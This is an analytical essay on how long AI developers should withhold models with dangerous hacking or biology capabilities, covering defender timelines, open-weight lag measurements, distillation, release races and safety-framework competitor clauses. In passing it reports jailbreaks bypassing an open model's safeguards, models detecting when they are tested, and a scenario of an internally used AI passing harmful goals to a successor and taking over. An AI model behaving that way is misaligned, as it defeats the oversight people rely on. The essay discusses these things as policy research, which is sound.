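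In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, uses the title phrase for the time available to defenders. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, he asked a public OpenAI model to examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. This is about the easiest case there is, because the site is simple and its only owner can change anything at any time. Brockman advises larger organisations to start by letting an AI agent read one body of code or a set of old security alerts, to leave the decisions to people, and to automate more as they gain confidence. He has an interest in selling such agents, though he recommends considering competitors' products as well. He gives no length for the window but warns that open-weight models are only a few months behind.

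### Defences against biological threats

Biological defences mostly take longer, and AI can do less to speed up the slow parts. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. Mass vaccination began that December. Most of those 11 months went on trials in people, manufacturing and approval, and this was by far the fastest vaccine development in history, with heavy public funding. A better AI model might have shortened the design stage, which was already short.

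Distribution can take longer still. Ee and Kraprayoon describe how China kept the virus largely under control for about two years but used less potent vaccines and left many elderly people, who were most at risk, unvaccinated. A wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Two years is far longer than any AI developer has offered defenders.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Toner also recommends, needs no scientific breakthrough. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. But the check does little good if the customer can buy from a company that doesn't screen, so nearly all suppliers have to take part. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and was still revising its rules in 2025.

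*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) groups such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy its effects. In biology, DNA screening can stop an attacker from obtaining the material, protective equipment can prevent infection, and treatment can limit the harm to those who fall ill. These measures take different amounts of time to prepare, and a country can stockpile masks long before it has a vaccine. The paper describes adaptation as a continuing cycle in which society identifies a risk, works out responses and puts them in place. Much of that cycle can begin before a dangerous model exists.

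### Why one length cannot fit both fields

Software defenders benefit from almost every week of a head start, because each patch protects the people who install it, whether or not the next one is ready. A sensible team also repairs the worst flaws first. A vaccine, by contrast, protects nobody until it has passed its trials and people have received it. An extra month of withholding might let a team like Mozilla's fix hundreds more flaws, but an extra month in the middle of a vaccine trial adds no protection unless the withholding continues until the trial succeeds.

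A delay of two or three months can therefore help a lot with securing major software but almost not at all with developing vaccines. A delay long enough to develop a new vaccine would keep a useful model from the public for a year or more, long after the fastest software teams had stopped gaining much from the extra time. It would probably also outlast Toner's adaptation buffer.

The time defenders need also varies widely within each field. Firefox can update itself within days, but hardware affected by Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer chips, can stay in service for decades, longer than any withholding period could last. When defences take this long, governments have to start on them before the capability appears, or use measures that don't require replacing the equipment, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

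A developer whose model is dangerous in both cybersecurity and biology can release different capabilities on different dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 for most purposes while continuing to block its cyber abilities, and a developer could restrict help with dangerous biology for even longer. This works only while the developer controls access, so the developer has to withhold an open-weight model until the slowest relevant defence is ready.

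## How soon others reach the same capability

Hospitals and vaccine makers may need years to prepare, but a developer can't give them years if attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere within months. Suppose defenders receive a model today and an equally capable open-weight model appears in 150 days. If the developer releases its own model after 120 days, defenders get a 120-day head start. If it waits 240 days, they get only 150 days, and for the remaining 90 the developer's customers have no access to its model while attackers use the open-weight one. The head start is the shorter of the withholding period and the diffusion lag, which is the time until an equally capable model is available elsewhere, so withholding a model for longer than the lag adds very little protection.

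Withholding still protects a little, because few amateurs could afford the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, though they may be able to rent access from a company that hosts the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. An attacker with only a home computer may therefore get a capability some months after a well-funded gang does.

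### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI has measured the lag in general ability twice. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index of hacking skills. AISI runs its own hacking tests and published the latest results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Source | Ability tested | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
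| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| AISI | Hacking (simulated networks only) | December 2026 | About 4½ |

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.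 This is a lenient test. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The earlier figure of three months averages almost three years of data, so the two results are poor evidence that the gap has grown.

AISI gives each model 70 short tasks, such as working out how an unfamiliar program operates, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

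In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, with Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network without a password, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model broke into the hardest network, which has no known weakness. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42.

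Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. The two are clearly in the same class on this kind of task, but they may not be on others. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, and AISI's December test did not cover exploit writing.

### Why the figures differ

Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, an index that relies on public benchmarks would make the lag between open and closed models look shorter than it is.

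Tests that are too easy can also make models look closer in capability than they are. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 seemed about equal in the spring partly because both scored close to the maximum on many benchmarks. Epoch AI could see a large gap in their ability to write exploits only after harder tests came out.

Lags tend to be longer on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, because a long attack requires a model to keep planning and recover from its mistakes. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK and US institutes, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack called The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into an attack that could run any code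 the attacker chose, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

K3.1 Pro shows an even sharper contrast between general ability and hacking. In October it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). But the GPT-6 Astra models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run, while K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 of its attempts. By early December, K3.1 Pro was also 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on the general index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Closed developers release in jumps, so the measured gap can be very different a week before a launch and a week after.

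Results also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model run tools, check its work and try again. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that a good harness closed most of the gap between open models and Claude Opus at finding bugs. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models in its July tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who works on a harness for a few weeks may be closer behind than the table suggests.

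Most of these lags are counted from the closed model's public release, although developers often use a model internally for months first. If defenders get access during those months, their head start is longer than the measured lag. Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), treats Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the arrival of similar abilities in an open model. Z.ai released the weights in late August, after an announced two-week delay, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that view, defenders had a head start of a little under five months over attackers who depend on open models.

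Barry's index suggests the head start lasted longer. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when it came out, it matched the closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview. Both accounts could be right, because Fasano and colleagues describe a threshold, the ability to build a complete attack without help, and a model can cross it while still scoring lower overall. If we count instead to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights in November, the head start was about seven months, still too short for open-source maintainers to clear their backlog.

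### How a capability spreads

Other developers probably most often reach the same capability because they were already working on it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was too soon for OpenAI to have copied it. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor its users and block some, but the defenders' head start now depended on both companies' precautions.

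A developer that already has a good model can also improve it quickly. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the long and expensive first stage, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot seems to have done much the same with K3.1 Pro, which Maier describes as K3's base with far more reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In July, K3 completed The Last Ones in only one of ten attempts. Three months later, its successor matched Mythos 5 on better-defended networks. A lag measured between one pair of models can therefore shrink within a few months.

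Published methods help everyone else reach the same capability sooner. A paper that explains a training technique lets rivals skip the failed experiments that led to it. A published harness improves models that people have already downloaded, so an open model can become more dangerous without anyone releasing a new one. Even an announcement helps a little, because rivals learn from it that the capability is within reach.

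Stealing the weights would be even faster, because a thief gets the whole capability at once and can remove the safeguards. The measured lags would not reveal a theft, since an intelligence agency that had stolen a model would be unlikely to upload it for others to test. The developer's head start over such an agency could be zero without the developer knowing. The developer would keep its head start over everyone else unless the thief shared the copy.

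### When the lag depends on the release

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires access to the stronger model, so rivals cannot distill a model until it is released.

This changes the calculation at the start of this section, which assumed a fixed lag. Suppose rivals would need seven months to reach a capability through their own research, but only three months to distil it once they can use the model. An open equivalent then appears in month seven or three months after release, whichever comes first. If the developer releases after two months, the open model arrives in month five. Releasing after four months delays it to month seven. Waiting six months delays it no further, because rivals' own research produces an equivalent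 in month seven anyway.

Up to the fourth month, each month of withholding delays the open copy by a month. A calculation that assumes a fixed lag would leave out this benefit. It would also leave out the opposite effect from Gallini's patent theory, that rivals try harder to get around a longer restriction.

How much of the lag depends on distillation was disputed throughout 2026. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, The Decoder reports. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers distillation the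 main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

Everyone in this argument has a stake in whether distillation explains the gap. If it does, the American case for restricting access is stronger, and Chinese developers deserve less credit for their work.

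Because of the suspension in June, Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on July 16. A company could collect a lot of answers for distillation in that time, but it would have had to train on them very quickly.

The Decoder raises the possibility that K3 is strong on general benchmarks but weak at hacking because Moonshot distilled it mostly from Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. That would make sense, because Fable 5 blocks most of the hacking work that a rival might want to copy. If this explanation is right, blocking a capability also protects it from distillation, and a developer could release the rest of the model without shortening the time rivals need to match the dangerous capability.

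K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is harder to explain by distillation. The model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attacks, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users, so Moonshot presumably could not collect many examples of it breaking into networks. More reinforcement learning is a simpler explanation, though Claude's answers may still have taught the Kimi models general skills, such as planning, that also help in an attack. For hacking at least, distillation seems to be one factor among several, so developers should not count on a longer wait to delay open equivalents by the same amount.

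### The autumn of 2026

The open models that reached these abilities had much weaker safeguards than closed ones. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so AISI didn't need such techniques.

Attacks increased at about the same time. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had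 seen.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

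The rise began just after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Open models probably contributed, since the British agency names them among the attackers' tools, but nobody has shown how much. Attackers could have used resold access to closed models even without any open release. Defenders were also publishing many more patches than before, and attackers could study these with whichever model they had. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead hundreds of companies to report a breach. To separate these causes, investigators would have to recover the attackers' tools and record which model each one used.

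The British description also suggests that the newest abilities may not have mattered much. If the attacks were familiar and ordinary precautions would have stopped them, an older open model might have been enough, and the main change may have been cheaper, easier attacks.

A few weeks into the autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little seemed to have changed since GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He revisited the argument on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a run of critical flaws that people had begun to call Black October. He largely stands by it but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and difficult period. He expects AI to speed up an existing problem rather than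 cause a sudden collapse.

Lambert is right that the most alarming warnings have not come true so far, but we cannot infer from the autumn what would have happened if the model had been openly released in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws, and had fixed hundreds in Firefox alone. An open release in April would have given attackers the same model before any of that work. Lambert considers withholding the model unnecessary, but it may partly explain why the outcome was milder.

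Open models also help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used one to analyse a break-in at the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

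The next capability to spread may be harder to defend against. The network that OpenAI's models broke into had passed a security review that found no way in. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the break-in. Faisal writes that AISI expects open models to reach the current closed frontier during 2027. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the British agency saw this autumn, but it may not stop an attacker with a model that can break into a well-maintained network.

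## What delay costs a developer that has competitors

An open-weight equivalent may take months to appear, but a rival company can release a closed model of similar ability within weeks. The rival can monitor its users, so its release may not help attackers much, but it gives the first developer's customers an alternative.

### Private and social costs

A developer that withholds a model loses revenue and permanently loses some users. Rivals may use the time to catch up technically. Delay also harms people outside the company. Firms go without a tool that would have saved them money, researchers get their results later, and patients wait longer for treatments that depend on those results. The public also learns less about what AI can do, so a legislator or a hospital manager may underestimate how soon they need to act.

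Competition can raise the private cost of delay while lowering its social cost. Suppose a firm pays a developer $100 a month for a model that saves it $220 in labour. The developer is withholding a better model that would save the firm $300 at the same price. If the firm keeps using the old model, the developer loses nothing, while the firm misses out on $80 a month. If the firm switches to a rival's model that saves $280 at the same price, the developer loses $100 a month, but the firm is only $20 a month worse off than it would be with the withheld model.

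Competition therefore increases what the developer loses from a delay and reduces what its customers lose. Most of the developer's loss is a transfer to the rival. Like the monopolist's profit in Nordhaus's model, this transfer is not a loss to society, so the developer's lost sales are a poor guide to what the public loses.

### Why each developer wants to release first

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Customers will spend $10 billion on the two models whenever they come out. If both release on the same day, each gets $5 billion. If one releases first, it gets $7 billion and the other gets $3 billion. Any release before defenders are ready also costs each company $1 billion in lost trust and stricter regulation, because the public blames the whole industry.

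| Payoffs in $ billion | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 6 |
| A releases now | A 6, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

The two companies face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If B waits, A earns $6 billion by releasing and $5 billion by waiting. If B releases, A earns $4 billion by releasing and $2 billion by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both release, and each earns $1 billion less than if both had waited.

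Even if two competing developers agree to release on day 90, each can gain by releasing on day 89, which gives the other a reason to release on day 88. Economists call this pre-emption. A one-day lead probably wins few customers, so real companies have less reason to keep moving the date earlier than this example suggests, but a lead of several weeks could be worth a lot.

If an early release costs each company $3 billion instead of $1 billion, a company that releases while the other waits earns $4 billion, less than the $5 billion it would earn by waiting. But if the other company releases, waiting earns nothing and releasing earns $2 billion. Each company will therefore wait if it trusts the other to wait. A promise that outsiders can check may be enough to make both wait in this version, whereas in the first version a company would profit from breaking it.

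### *Racing to the Precipice*

The payoff table allows only two choices, but a developer can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

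A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives:

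*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
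|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader therefore takes less care when a rival is close behind. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Public benchmarks put today's developers closer to this case than to one in which teams know nothing about capabilities. Keeping results secret isn't an easy remedy, though, because secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

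The model concerns building an AI, but withholding a finished one is also a precaution that uses up a developer's lead. Some of the model's assumptions probably overstate the danger of a race to release. It assumes that only one team can win, whereas two AI companies can both sell their systems, and a company that hosts its system can withdraw it after a mistake. Another assumption, that a team that causes a disaster loses everything, understates the danger, because a real developer, like the vendor in Arora and colleagues' model, bears only part of the harm it causes. The direction of the results is more believable than the percentages.

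Real developers appear to be cutting back on precautions. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days rather than weeks to study a model before release. These testers depend on companies' goodwill for access, so they have little power to insist on more time. Competition is unlikely to be the only cause of the shorter testing periods, since testing has also become more expensive and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

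### How a rival changed the value of withholding Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and only 16 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to AISI, the two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen in its testing.

In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were both well above that trend. Six of AISI's tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. These scores were so high that the tests could hardly measure the difference between the two models.

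The models differed more on the simulated networks. In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI also released its model more widely than Anthropic, which had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published that month, argues against restricting such models to a very small number of partners, because attackers already have useful tools and won't wait. It calls for "controlled acceleration", with stricter vetting for more powerful access, and proposes reaching small hospitals and water utilities through security companies. The argument suited OpenAI, which had a competing product to sell,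 but Anthropic later moved in the same direction.

GPT-5.5 reduced the value of withholding Mythos Preview but did not eliminate it. If attackers could get past OpenAI's safeguards, defenders' exclusive access to the abilities the two models shared ended after 16 days. But by Epoch AI's estimates, Mythos Preview was still four or five months of normal progress ahead at writing exploits, and Anthropic could protect that advantage by waiting.

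According to Epoch AI, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This is mild evidence that OpenAI's release was safe enough, but weaker evidence that an open release of Mythos Preview would have been, because Mythos Preview was better at turning flaws into attacks and would have come without OpenAI's monitoring.

Anthropic kept the model from the public for another 47 days after OpenAI's release. In the payoff table, a company should release at once if its rival already has. Anthropic may have waited because GPT-5.5 was not a full substitute for its model, so it had less to lose. This would fit Armstrong and colleagues' result that a larger lead allows more caution. Anthropic was also still selling its older models, and it may have expected more blame for an attack than the table reflects.

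### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting deployment.

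Some of these conditions now depend on what competitors do. OpenAI previously said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The "marginal risk" clause in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

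The framework also lets OpenAI take rivals into account without announcing that they influenced its decision. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the group may consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two narrower promises to delay. Anthropic will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained if it clearly leads, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

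Both promises apply to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The policy's table of dangerous capabilities has no separate entry for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

The second promise suits the version of the game in which each company will wait if it trusts the other. It is less useful when a rival is careless or has safeguards that are hard to judge. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

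The main argument for competitor clauses is that relaxing safeguards may cause no additional harm if attackers can already use an equivalent model freely. Anthropic adds that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

The argument against them is that each developer can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to another developer's. Suppose two companies' safeguards stop 90% of attempted misuse and a third company's stop only 40%. Under OpenAI's last condition, the first two could lower theirs to just above 40%. An attacker would then have three easy services to use instead of one, with more computing capacity and different strengths. Each company could say that its change made little difference, even though together they had made misuse much easier. OpenAI's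 condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if the company considers how its rivals are likely to respond.

It is also hard to confirm that a rival has equivalent capability. In April, a developer could have wrongly concluded from the nearly maxed-out benchmarks that GPT-5.5 had removed any reason to withhold Mythos Preview. A competitor clause should therefore require a comparison on tests that neither model has nearly maxed out, and testers need more than a few days to run that comparison.

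Anthropic's policy makes it somewhat harder for the company to use a rival as an excuse to go ahead. If the company relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify its decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must describe how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors'. However, both the board and the trust are part of the company's own governance.

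### When a longer wait widens the gap

A developer can withhold a model from everyone else and still use it to build the next one. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before selected defenders got access and 15 weeks before a model of the same class reached the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such gaps can make society less safe.

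The post is mainly about an AI system taking over, either for its own purposes or on behalf of a few people. In its scenario, a company first uses a model internally to automate AI research, and that model helps create a more powerful successor. If the first model has harmful goals, it may pass them on. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, people may be unable to recognise the problem or stop the system. Delaying public release does not slow the earlier steps, and it leaves outsiders knowing less about what is happening. The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

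Its author is tentative and concedes that public release has drawbacks. Delaying the first models that could enable catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term, but the effect over the next one to five years is less clear. Releasing a model also lets other companies use it for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which the author thinks is plausibly the biggest drawback.

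The author thinks Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of global catastrophe. But a model can do serious damage without causing a global catastrophe, for example by helping criminals hack into hospitals. Project Glasswing was meant to reduce that kind of harm, so defenders may have needed the time even if catastrophe was unlikely.

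The concern about public knowledge is more persuasive. Publishing test results and letting outsiders examine the model worked only to some extent for Mythos Preview. AISI's tests in April gave the public independent evidence of what the model could do, but people were still arguing in June about whether Anthropic had exaggerated, partly because most of them couldn't try it. The post maintains that access for a select group misses most of the benefits of a full release.

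A large gap can also give a company private power. AI Frontiers points out that a company whose model speeds up AI research has good reason not to sell that advantage to competitors. Google's engineers already use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. For such a company, the delay cost may be small or even negative, because faster research makes up for the lost sales. Withholding then resembles a patent in that the holder benefits from a longer term, so a rule may need to set a maximum delay as well as a minimum.

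AI Frontiers proposes keeping the period of internal use but making it less secret. The US government would require companies to disclose their most capable internal models and how they use them, and government testing would begin earlier in development. Anthropic's policy already commits it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has publicly analysed. These measures would let outsiders object before a release decision, but they would not give rival firms or the public the same research tools, so they do more to address secrecy than concentrated power.

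Slowing internal use addresses that power more directly. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research is a small step in this direction, though competitors can take advantage of it as they can of a delayed release. Under the post's preferred approach, companies would publicly release models close to automating AI research before using them for that research. The developer would then have no private head start, but if the model were also good at hacking, defenders would get no head start on attackers.

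A developer can avoid part of this conflict by releasing most of a model's abilities while restricting the dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This narrows the gap in public knowledge and recovers some of the lost revenue, while still giving defenders time to repair their systems.

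## Calculating the best withholding period

The best withholding period depends on how fast defenders fix flaws, how soon others reach the same capability, and how much is lost with each day of delay. The formula below combines these three factors as an illustration. One of its inputs is invented, so how the result changes with each input is more informative than the number of days it gives.

### An illustrative formula

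Suppose attackers would do harm *H* if they got the model before defenders had fixed anything. Defenders fix a constant proportion of the remaining flaws each day, so after *t* days the harm has fallen to *H*·*e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time to fix a flaw. After *m* days, 37% of the harm remains. Withholding costs *c* a day. Each day there is also a chance *h* that somebody ends the defenders' head start by publishing an equally capable open-weight model. The average wait for such a model is 1/*h* days.

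Waiting one more day prevents (*H*/*m*)·*e*^(−*t*/*m*) of harm but causes a loss of *c*. As with Nordhaus's patent term, the withholding period is best when the gain from extending it slightly equals the loss.

The answer also depends on what the developer does when an equal open model appears. With a flexible plan, it releases its own model at once. It then pays for an extra day only if no equal model has appeared, which is also the only case in which the extra day helps. The chance of a rival therefore drops out, and the best planned period is:

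*t* = *m* ln(*H*/(*cm*))

A developer that has committed to a fixed date keeps paying for delay after the equal model appears. The benefit of an extra day has to be multiplied by *e*^(−*ht*), the chance that the head start still exists, and the best date becomes:

*t* = ln(*H*/(*cm*)) / (*h* + 1/*m*)

In this example, *m* is 63 days, the software sector's average, and 1/*h* is 165 days, the middle of AISI's range of four to seven months. The third input, *H*/*c*, is invented. Setting it to 315 days assumes that immediate release would do as much harm as 315 days of delay. With these inputs, the best flexible plan is to withhold for 101 days, and the best fixed release date is day 73.

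The two plans are more alike than they look. An equally capable model has a 46% chance of cutting the flexible plan's 101 days short, so that plan lasts 76 days on average. Counting both the delay and the remaining harm, the flexible plan still has the smallest total loss, equivalent to 187 days of delay, compared with 206 for the fixed date and 315 for immediate release.

Doubling *H* adds 44 days to the flexible plan, and multiplying it by ten adds 145. Small errors in estimating the harm therefore change the result fairly little, but the estimates of people who disagree about the dangers of AI can easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

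As with disclosure deadlines, releasing too early is worse than releasing too late by the same amount. Missing the best fixed date by six weeks is as bad as 27 days of delay if the release is early and 15 days if it is late.

### Why slow defenders can weaken the case for waiting

One might expect slower defenders to need a longer withholding period. In this model that is true only up to a point.

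| Mean time to fix a flaw (days) | Best flexible plan (days) | Best fixed date (day) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 40 |
| 30 | 71 | 60 |
| 63 | 101 | 73 |
| 116 | 116 | 68 |
| 200 | 91 | 41 |
| 300 | 15 | 5 |
| 315 or more | 0 | 0 |

The first day of withholding prevents the most harm, *H*/*m*. Once *m* exceeds *H*/*c*, even that day's benefit is smaller than the loss from delaying release by a day. If defenders need 400 days on average, withholding the model for a year prevents 60% of the harm. That benefit only offsets the loss from 189 of the 365 days of delay.

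Slow defenders are still in danger, and immediate release would expose them to all of *H*. The formula implies only that waiting is an inefficient way to protect them. Sending engineers to a water company or disconnecting old equipment from the internet may protect them better. Such help also makes waiting more worthwhile, because defenders get more done each day.

An average fix time can be misleading when some defenders are much slower than others. Suppose half the harm would fall on organisations that take 20 days to fix a flaw and half on organisations that take 400. The best flexible plan withholds the capability for about 50 days, by which time the slow group has removed only 12% of its share of the harm. A developer that put the average of 210 days into the formula would wait 85 days, mostly for organisations that would still not be ready.

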